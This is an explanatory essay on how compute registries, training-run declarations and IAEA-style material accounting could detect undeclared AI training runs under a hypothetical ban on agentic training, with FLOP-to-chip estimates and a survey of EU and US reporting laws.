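# Compute Registries and the Detection of Undeclared AI Training Runs

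## What a hidden training run is and what it needs

Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A compute registry is an official record of those chips, the training runs that use them, or both ("compute" means computing work and the hardware that does it). If a law or treaty restricted some kinds of training, inspectors could compare the registry with chip shipments, electricity use, cloud rentals and satellite images of buildings. An undeclared run, meaning one that should have been declared under the rules but wasn't, might then show up as a mismatch, depending mostly on its size.

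Inspectors would start from hardware because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that people can copy data and algorithms freely, while chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper not yet peer-reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered accounting for electricity instead, but preferred chips because electricity has so many other uses.

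### A rule against training agents, with predictors exempt

Suppose a law restricts agentic training, meaning training that makes a model pursue goals through sequences of actions, but exempts models that only predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a basis for this exemption. It argues that the gravest dangers of advanced AI come from agency, and proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. This system would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that gives probabilistic answers to questions. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm in an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it.

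*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the design that specifies training more exactly. The model's training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities it starts from). What happens in the world after the model releases a prediction is never used as a training reward, which excludes any reinforcement learning that would give the model a preference about the future.

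Whether training rewards outcomes in the world is an imperfect legal test for exempting a model. Bengio and his co-authors suspect that ordinary language models pick up human drives just from imitating human text, so on their reasoning a model does not qualify for the exemption merely because it was trained without reinforcement learning. Their Predictor needs specially prepared data that marks who claimed what, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for that preparation but does not give a finished algorithm. The safety argument also covers only the Predictor itself. Someone could openly train an exempt model and then use ordinary software to build it into an agent, a use that Bengio and his co-authors say their guarantees do not preclude.

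No such law exists. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal definitions, found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. The nearest proposal is probably *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which suggests that regulators measure how much agency a system has and set an enforceable limit on it.

The most prominent ban now before the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a different test. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the test is based on what a system can do, a sufficiently capable predictor might also be banned. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders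 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) still discussed it as a proposal in November 2026.

Nobody has tried to catch an undeclared agentic run under this kind of regime, so the evidence on how well one would work comes from export controls on chips, reporting laws, simulations, laboratory tests and the history of arms control.

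### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each next token. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage.

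Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug or finding something on the web, often over many steps. A program, a person or another model scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a standard way of teaching an AI new tasks through goal-seeking behaviour, so a rule against agentic training would mostly apply to this stage.

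Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. Under the hypothetical law, it would be legal for any lawfully trained model. It matters to a verifier (whoever checks the declarations) because it runs on the same chips as training and is an obvious cover story for a hidden training run.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. For pre-training there is a common rule of thumb:

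training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to correct each parameter takes about twice as many, or another 4. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or 10^24 FLOP. Inference needs only the first step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

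Reinforcement learning combines generation and training. The model first generates attempts, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the training program then updates the model on them, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If each attempt is used for one update, the total FLOP is around 8 × parameters × tokens generated. The number of tokens is much harder to predict, since it depends on the tasks, the length of the attempts and how good the model already was.

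This leaves a gap in the assumed regime that an operator (whoever runs the chips) could exploit without clever concealment. The operator could declare a large pre-training run as exempt, which it may well be, and hide only the reinforcement learning. Or the operator could skip pre-training and start from a model whose parameters someone else has published. If the open part took 10^25 FLOP and the hidden part took a tenth of that (a purely illustrative fraction), the verifier would be looking for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

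### From FLOP to chips and power

No instrument measures FLOP from outside a building. What a verifier can look for is chips and electricity, so the sizes need converting. The common yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres, and analysts count other chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same processing speed. The number of chips a run needs is

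chips = training FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job actually uses. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

An H100 with an assumed peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), delivers about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Each chip is assumed to need 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server, network equipment and cooling. The results are calculated from these assumptions, not measured on real runs.

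| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power while running | Electricity over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 29 | about 40 kW | about 97 MWh |
| 10^24 | about 290 | about 0.4 MW | about 970 MWh |
| 10^25 | about 2,900 | about 4 MW | about 9,700 MWh |
| 10^26 | about 29,000 | about 40 MW | about 97,000 MWh |

The top row is four servers of eight chips each, which together draw less power than one rapid charger for electric cars. The bottom row is an industrial facility with a large grid connection. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone could detect hidden training arises because people have different rows in mind. Reporting thresholds in existing laws fall in the lower two rows, but better algorithms keep reducing the size of run needed to produce dangerous capabilities.

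*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Under the table's assumptions, training them in 100 days would take roughly 1,160 and 1,450 H100s, drawing 1.6 and 2 MW respectively. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22, which three H100s can reach in 100 days.

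All of these assumptions can vary. An amateurish or awkwardly distributed run might well reach only 20% utilisation, which would double every figure in the table. Newer chips do more operations a second, so a run needs fewer physical chips and usually less power, though the count in H100-equivalents stays the same. Time makes the biggest difference. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 2,900 H100s to finish in ten days, but only about 80 H100s and 110 kW if the operator is willing to wait a year. The longer run also gives informants and inspectors more time to find it.

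### Where a run can be

The most ordinary place to hide a training run is a declared cluster. The operator has told the verifier about the chips and says they are serving customers, but uses some of their time for an undeclared run. This is easy on a large cluster because the run takes up little of the capacity. A 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 3% of the capacity of 10,000 H100s, and 0.3% of the capacity of 100,000. A method that estimates a cluster's total work only to within a few per cent will struggle to detect it.

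A hidden run can also use rented cloud machines. The owner of the chips may have declared everything correctly and not know what a customer is doing. The customer can split the work between providers or rent in a country that has not joined the regime. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions this second option as a weakness of schemes that rely on tracing where chips are. Renting also makes it harder to tell whether the provider or the customer is to blame for a violation, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They suggest reporting duties as a partial answer, because a provider that could be expected to notice a violation and did not report it would itself come under suspicion.

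Hidden sites are places with AI chips that the owner has not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to conceal one: put it underground, pump the waste heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where another heavy load attracts little notice. These measures are for the larger sites in the lower rows of the table. A site with 290 chips draws 0.4 MW, as much as many ordinary commercial buildings, so its owner would have little need for them.

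Finally, an operator can spread one run across many small sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP could use 29 sites with 100 chips each, with each site drawing about 140 kW. Chips that train one model together have to keep combining their parameter updates, and links between buildings are far slower than links inside one. How much this slows training is an important open question. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that the loss will be minimal and conclude that small data centres need governing as well as large ones. This is an assumption rather than a finding, and they call it pessimistic, chosen so that their proposals would still work if it proved true. Even a large slowdown might not stop an operator from splitting a run, though. If splitting halved the run's utilisation, the operator would need 58 such sites, which is inconvenient but not obviously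 prohibitive.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect covert runs to be highly distributed, and give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could join others in a large run. By the table's arithmetic, 5,000 H100s alone can complete 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so their concern applies to the very largest runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP fits in a few dozen servers, so its operator has little need to distribute it. They recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because training can be distributed and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

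Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Scher and Thiergart note that a connection too slow for training updates can still carry the text a model produces. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is producing text, so remote sites could generate attempts and send them to a central site that updates the model. The central site would still have to send out new copies of the model from time to time, so this only partly reduces the need for fast connections.

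### Accounting for known clusters and ruling out unknown ones

Baker and colleagues, adapting a scheme used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, split the search for undeclared compute use into two subgoals. The verifier must show that all work done on declared clusters is accounted for, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. Such a cluster could be a decentralised collection of chips under one owner's control, or it could sit inside a known data centre. If both claims hold, no large undeclared run can exist, because there is no hardware left for it to run on.

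The first subgoal covers runs on declared clusters and on machines rented from cloud companies within the regime. The second covers runs at hidden sites and at scattered small ones. If a cloud company is in a country outside the regime, its clusters are in practice undeclared too, even if it advertises its services.

These methods find runs and hardware, whereas telling whether a declared model is an agent takes inspection of the model.

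In both subgoals, Baker and colleagues use "large" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. On the table's assumptions, two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the framework covers runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but not necessarily runs of 10^24 or 10^23. They set this limit deliberately, for two good reasons. Checking smaller uses would mean intruding on small clusters and eventually on consumer hardware, and it is hard to distinguish a small violation from noise with methods that rely on sampling and approximation. Smaller runs could still do harm, however, and a regime meant to cover runs of 10^24 FLOP would need more than this framework offers.

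The verifier has to achieve both subgoals, because a violator who understands the system will pick the route where detection is less likely. If the verifier would catch 90% of undeclared runs on known clusters but only 30% of those at hidden sites, the regime's real detection rate is close to 30%, and more effort on known clusters would barely raise it.

A violator can also use both routes. Half of a 10^25 FLOP run might take place on a declared cluster and half at a hidden site, with each half below the size that would raise an alarm. The two sites need not be connected, because the operator can train for a while at one, copy the parameters onto a drive and continue at the other. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit, here 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier covers the four hiding places with four separate methods, then by the same reasoning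 each method would have to catch a run a quarter the size of the limit, which is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 720 H100s for 100 days.

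## How nuclear inspectors account for material

The two-part search that Baker and colleagues describe, for misuse of known clusters and for undeclared clusters, is modeled on nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not taking uranium or plutonium for weapons. Much of this work consists of checking accounts of nuclear material. The plant's operator keeps the accounts, the state reports them to the IAEA, and the inspectors make enough measurements of their own to judge whether the accounts are right.

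### Closing the balance

Each set of accounts must cover a bounded area, called a material balance area. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as an area where the operator can determine every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. The area can be a whole plant or a single step in a process. The operator lists what it contains at the start, then records every delivery and shipment, along with smaller changes such as waste and radioactive decay.

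The operator of a tank of plutonium solution has to measure the solution's volume, concentration and mix of isotopes. Inspectors repeat some of these measurements by sending a sample to a laboratory or measuring the radiation from a closed container. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material they have already checked.

At the end of the period, usually a year, the operator measures everything in the area again and closes the balance:

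material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the operator finds 545 kg, the material unaccounted for is 5 kg.

Whether 5 kg matters depends partly on the kind of site. In a store of fuel assemblies, the operator counts whole objects, so the balance should be exactly zero. Any other result means a clerical mistake or a missing object, and the inspectors have to find out which. Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases hardly ever balance exactly, because every measurement is slightly off and some material stays in the equipment. The result can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium. *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium accounts for 2004 by the Tokyo citizens' group CNIC, calls such discrepancies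 inevitable wherever a process involves large amounts of plutonium. Plants of this type, which enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel, are the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable*.

### Telling diversion from error

Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out. If an operator weighs 100 equal batches, each with a random error of 1%, the total will typically be off by about 0.1%. A systematic error, such as a scale that always reads 1% heavy, affects every batch in the same way, so the total is 1% too high however many batches there are.

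Inspectors combine the errors in all four parts of the balance into one standard deviation, written σ. If the four errors are independent,

σ = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing)

The IAEA expects plants in normal operation to achieve a σ of 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. These values come from operating experience in the 1970s.

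Inspectors then test whether the material unaccounted for is too large to be explained by measurement error. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, the result will be within 2σ of zero about 95% of the time, and within 3σ about 99.7% of the time. Inspectors choose a limit in advance and investigate any result beyond it. A tighter limit lets them detect smaller thefts but also leads them to investigate more plants where nothing is missing. The IAEA generally keeps the false-alarm rate (how often the test indicates a loss when there is none) to about 1%. In its 2001 glossary, it put the usual maximum at 5%.

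The detection floor, the smallest diversion that the test detects with a stated probability, is well above the alarm limit. If the limit is 2σ and someone removes exactly 2σ of material, the alarm goes off only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result down as up. For a 90% chance of an alarm, the missing amount has to be about 3.3σ.

A diverter who understands this can remove a modest amount without falsifying any records. The loss then appears in the balance as material unaccounted for, where it looks like ordinary error. If nobody checks the waste, he can also bring the balance back towards zero by overstating how much material the plant discarded.

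A diverter can also leave the books unchanged, as if the material were still there. The accounts then show no discrepancy, and an inspector will notice only by measuring one of the emptied containers. A state can also borrow material from another plant to fill the gap during an inspection, which is why the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. Similarly, the operator of an AI cluster could either hide a training run in the uncertainty about how hard its chips worked or falsify its logs.

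### How much, how soon and how surely

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA sets its goals in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs. The table shows the detection goals from the 2001 edition of the glossary, along with the quantities and conversion times, which are the same in both editions.

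| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
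| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA intends detection times to correspond roughly to conversion times. For plutonium metal, however, a well-prepared state could have the components in ten days, while the inspectors allow themselves a month. Transport and final assembly would take longer. The IAEA can loosen its goals in a state where it has already concluded that there is no undeclared material.

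The yearly balance is mainly a check against slow diversion, in which someone takes a little at a time until it adds up to a significant quantity. For sudden diversions the inspectors make interim visits and measure a random sample of the containers. They work out the size of the sample from

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified items and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. The reasoning behind it is short. A sample of n items leaves out any particular item with probability 1 − n/N, so it leaves out all d falsified ones with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

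If a store has 1,000 containers with 0.5 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter has to empty 16 of them to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty container, β is 0.1 and n is 134.04, which inspectors round up to 135. A 50% chance takes 43 containers and a 20% chance takes 14. These are the IAEA's standard high, medium and low detection probabilities, so a sample at the low level would miss the diversion four times out of five.

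The required sample grows quickly when the diverter needs fewer items. If each of the 1,000 containers held 8 kg, the diverter would need to empty only one, and inspectors would need to check 900 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise a falsified container when they measure it. A diverter could take 8 g from every container instead of emptying 16 of them. Every container in the sample would then be short, but only by 1.6%, which a quick radiation check could easily miss. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between fast methods that detect empty or fake containers and slower, more precise ones that detect small shortfalls.

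### Measurement error at a large plutonium plant

This accounting works reasonably well until a plant gets very large. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is designed to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. SRS Watch (2023), an American group that monitors nuclear sites, cites an estimate by Japan's electric power companies that this would yield 6.6 tonnes of plutonium. An error of one per cent would be 66 kg, or a little over eight significant quantities. IPFM, an international panel of experts on fissile materials, puts the design output at about 8 tonnes, which would make the error ten significant quantities.

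With a σ of 66 kg and a limit of 2σ, the alarm goes off when more than 132 kg appears to be missing. At a plant where nothing has been diverted, that would happen in about 2.3% of years. If someone took 8 kg, or one significant quantity, during the year, the chance would rise to only about 3.0%, so the test would be nearly useless against a theft of that size. To be detected with 90% probability, a diversion would have to reach about 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities.

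These figures come from the plant's design and the IAEA's general error rate, not from the plant's accounts. Rokkasho was still unfinished, and 25 years late, when SRS Watch wrote about it. As early as 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

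Closing the balance more often helps much more against sudden theft than against slow diversion. At 6.6 tonnes a year, the plant would process 550 kg a month, so σ, at 1% of throughput, would be 5.5 kg. A monthly balance would have a 90% chance of catching a sudden theft of about 18 kg, compared with 217 kg for a yearly balance, though 18 kg is still more than two significant quantities. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove only about 0.7 kg a month. Adding up the twelve balances helps if their errors are independent, since σ for the whole year would then be 19 kg and the detection floor about 62 kg. If the errors are systematic, the total is no more accurate than a single yearly balance. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the difficulty of measuring material still inside the equipment in the middle of a month.

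The calculation shows the limits of the accounts alone, not how easily a thief could carry plutonium out of the building. At plants with large amounts of plutonium, the IAEA can also have inspectors present continuously and use seals, cameras and radiation detectors. At a plant of this size, inspectors have to depend heavily on these other measures.

### The argument over 8 kilograms

The comparison looks even worse if 8 kg is too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would lower the plutonium figure to roughly 1 kg. They argued that the existing figures are based on early, inefficient bombs and that a technically advanced state would need much less material. The IAEA applies the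 same figures to every state, however advanced it is.

The IAEA says that a significant quantity is not a critical mass and that it allows for unavoidable losses when a state converts and shapes the material. Such losses justify a figure higher than the amount in a finished weapon, but they don't really answer Cochran and Paine, because the losses would have to consume seven-eighths of the material to explain the whole difference. The IAEA's definition also refers to the amount from which a bomb "cannot be excluded", which suggests using the low end of the range.

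A lower figure would make inspection much harder. In the store of 1,000 half-kilogram containers, a diverter who needed only 1 kg would have to empty two containers instead of 16, and inspectors would have to sample 684 containers instead of 135 for a 90% chance of detection. At Rokkasho, the expected error would be 66 significant quantities instead of eight. An inspectorate would understandably be slow to adopt a goal it had so little hope of meeting, even if the physics supported it.

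### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts cover only the material reported in them. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme, which the IAEA's safeguards had largely missed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes the failure to loopholes such as undeclared sites and foreign procurement. Inspectors could have balanced the accounts at every declared site in Iraq and still learned little about activity elsewhere.

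Iraq's comprehensive agreement with the IAEA covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, so the rules did not allow Iraq to keep its other sites secret. But routine inspections took place at declared sites, and the inspectors had few practical ways to look for others. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but only after consulting the state concerned.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Existing agreements already allowed some of the changes, such as swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material during inspections. Others needed new legal powers, which the IAEA set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places.

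Inspectors still depend heavily on outside help to find secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that they combine tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, with their own more limited information. They then investigate suspicious sites, and they do this much more often under the Additional Protocol because the political bar is lower.

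States can choose whether to accept the protocol, and their choice affects what the IAEA can conclude. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in the early 2020s, the IAEA found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries and was still evaluating another 60 for undeclared material and activities. For 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA could vouch only for the material they had declared.

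Baker finds no known major failures of the system that includes the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there have been few known attempts at serious violations and a successful one might have gone undetected. The failures of the earlier system offer a firmer lesson for AI. A regime that spent years perfecting its accounts of declared clusters and left hidden sites for later would repeat the IAEA's mistake.

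### How far the method carries over to AI

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects that a manufacturer can number, so a register of chips resembles a store of fuel assemblies, where the count should match the records exactly and measurement error can't explain a missing item. Inspectors could use the same sampling formula to check that the chips on a list are present.

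*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec's counterpart to a plant's list of nuclear material is a confidential report on a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand such reports. But she thinks independent researchers could soon build an AI version of the IAEA's database of news, trade and scientific publications without anyone's permission.

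Computing work is much harder to account for than nuclear material, because there is no closing stock of FLOP to measure. If someone removes plutonium from a store in March, an inspection in December can still find the store short. But a chip that spent March on an undeclared run looks the same in April as one that was idle. The run does produce a trained model, but the operator can copy that file onto a drive and take it away. A verifier therefore has to record the work while it is happening or rely on the operator's records, and cannot fill a gap in the recording by measuring again later.

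Timeliness also works differently for compute. The conversion time for plutonium depends on its chemical form. The equivalent for compute is the length of a training run, which the operator can shorten by using more chips. A verifier who checked every month would catch a 100-day run while it was still going, but could miss the same run if the operator used ten times as many chips and finished in ten days.

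Perhaps the most awkward difference is that a significant quantity of compute would not stay the same. The IAEA used 8 kg for plutonium in 2001 and still used it in 2022, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. Better algorithms, however, keep lowering the compute that a dangerous model needs. Baker suggests updating the threshold to keep pace, but each reduction makes the verifier's job harder, just as Cochran and Paine's proposed eightfold cut would for the IAEA. The IAEA has avoided that cut for three decades, whereas an AI regime might have to make cuts of that size routinely.

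AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones into China, and the few countries that now dominate chip production may not do so for long. The commentary also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. This makes it hard to define a significant quantity of compute, since there may be no particular number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous.

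Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are also sceptical of the analogy. They accept that advanced AI, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs, and they name compute as one part of AI that governments can control. But they put more weight on two other differences. People can copy a model freely once a developer has released it. A country can also run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, whereas no comparable line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI.

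Their point about copying applies to what a compute registry could achieve after a model's release, but has little bearing on whether inspectors could detect the training run beforehand. The lack of a clear line between agentic and exempt training is a bigger difficulty for a rule against agentic training. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they can't tell from a FLOP count whether a run was exempt.

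Smuggling seems a weaker objection, because nuclear controls have also been evaded. Allison and Herzog mention the illicit procurement network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, which pushed governments to combine trade and shipping data in new ways. A control can still be useful if the amount smuggled is small compared with what a violator needs. That might be true of chips for the largest training runs, but it is much less likely for a run that needs only 29 of them.

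Baker makes the best case for the analogy, though a qualified one. He thinks the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties, such as protecting commercial secrets and paying for inspections, could be reduced to a level that states managed to handle in nuclear arms control. He roughly calculates that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower. To reduce the difficulties this far, engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early, with the authority to extend it later, just as all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

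He also points out that states currently give AI security a fairly low priority and may be less willing to pay for verification than they were in the nuclear case. His argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips, provided that ordinary commercial chips don't offer a loophole. Like the two-part search, it doesn't necessarily extend to runs of 10^24 FLOP.

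## Registers of declared training runs

An inspector who learns that 3,000 H100s have spent three months training a model has learned very little, because companies routinely do this legally. A register of training runs lets the inspector compare the finding with what the operator declared. If the operator declared a run of about that size, at that site and in those months, the inspector can check whether the declaration is true. Failing to declare the run is a violation, whatever the chips were training.

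Making omission from the register a violation helps because the purpose of a finished run is hard to prove. The operator holds the code, data and model, and can delete or replace all three. To prove an omission, inspectors need to show only that a run took place, exceeded the size limit and is missing from the register. Baker and colleagues suggest treating obstruction similarly. A regime could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and inspectors could presume that it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

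Employees can also check a declaration. An engineer may not know that her employer is breaking the rules, but she may know that her team used 8,000 chips in March when the declaration lists 2,000. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier meet staff privately and show them the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. They doubt that this would work against an employer that kept its teams separate and picked loyal people for the secret team.

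### Why exempt runs must be declared too

The hypothetical law would need to register training runs for predictors as well as agentic runs. If it covered only agentic runs, the operator of any run that inspectors discovered would say that it had been training a predictor, and could even train a small predictor afterwards and present it as the result. A declaration made before the run starts commits the operator to one account while inspectors can still test it.

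The declaration has to include more than a FLOP count for a verifier to apply the test based on Bengio and colleagues' work, which is whether training rewards outcomes in the world. The verifier would look for evidence of this in the training code and data. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare both, along with the model's parameters and some intermediate results. The verifier could then re-run short, random segments of the training and check that the results roughly match those declared. The method is unfinished, since an operator might be able to fake results that pass this check. Companies would also be handing over their most valuable secrets, so the checks would have to run on computers that both sides trust and that release little more than a pass or a fail.

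Registers also have to list exempt runs, because a verifier who compares a cluster's total computation with its declared computation will see the same gap whether the missing run trained an agent or a weather model.

The register also has to track a model after its exempt run ends, because the operator could later turn it into an agent with a much smaller reinforcement learning run. European guidelines already contain a version of this idea. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a compressed copy of a large model, or a smaller model that learned from it, is assigned the original's training FLOP as well as its own. If a register counted compute this way, a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting the work into a large open run and a small hidden one and claiming that only the small one counted,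 though inspectors would still have to find the hidden run.

The main objection to these registers is that they burden harmless research. Requiring developers to declare only runs above a minimum size reduces the burden, but the register then omits every smaller run.

### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

No existing law creates a register of training runs in this sense. The closest laws require developers to report very large models. Their thresholds are all higher than the 10^24 FLOP at which hidden reinforcement learning might plausibly take place, except for a lower threshold for biological models in a repealed US order.

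| Law | Threshold | What developers must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in total | That a model meets the threshold, with supporting information | Two weeks after meeting it or learning that it will | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 and the rule proposed under it | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, protection of the model's parameters, safety test results, large clusters | Every quarter, under the proposed rule | Left to the Defense Production Act | Order revoked in January 2025, rule never completed |
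| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and serious safety incidents | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | A safety framework, safety incidents, and a registration statement identifying the developer | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration due to start in November 2026 |

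The European duty applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers can know well in advance that a run will cross the threshold, so the two-week notice period should often start before training does. But if a developer claims to have realised this only when the run crossed it, the notice may arrive too late for anyone to observe the run. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

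The Act also lets the European Commission designate a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, once it becomes aware of the model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The Commission can also request documents, evaluate models and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can use these powers only if it already knows about the model or the company behind it.

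The Commission first used its investigatory powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The second set is a modest example of how an omission can start an inquiry, since the Commission could see which companies hadn't published a required document. According to Mondaq, neither set concerned models that developers had failed to notify the Commission about. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

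The threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as under review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold would keep the list of models short but make it even less useful for finding small hidden runs.

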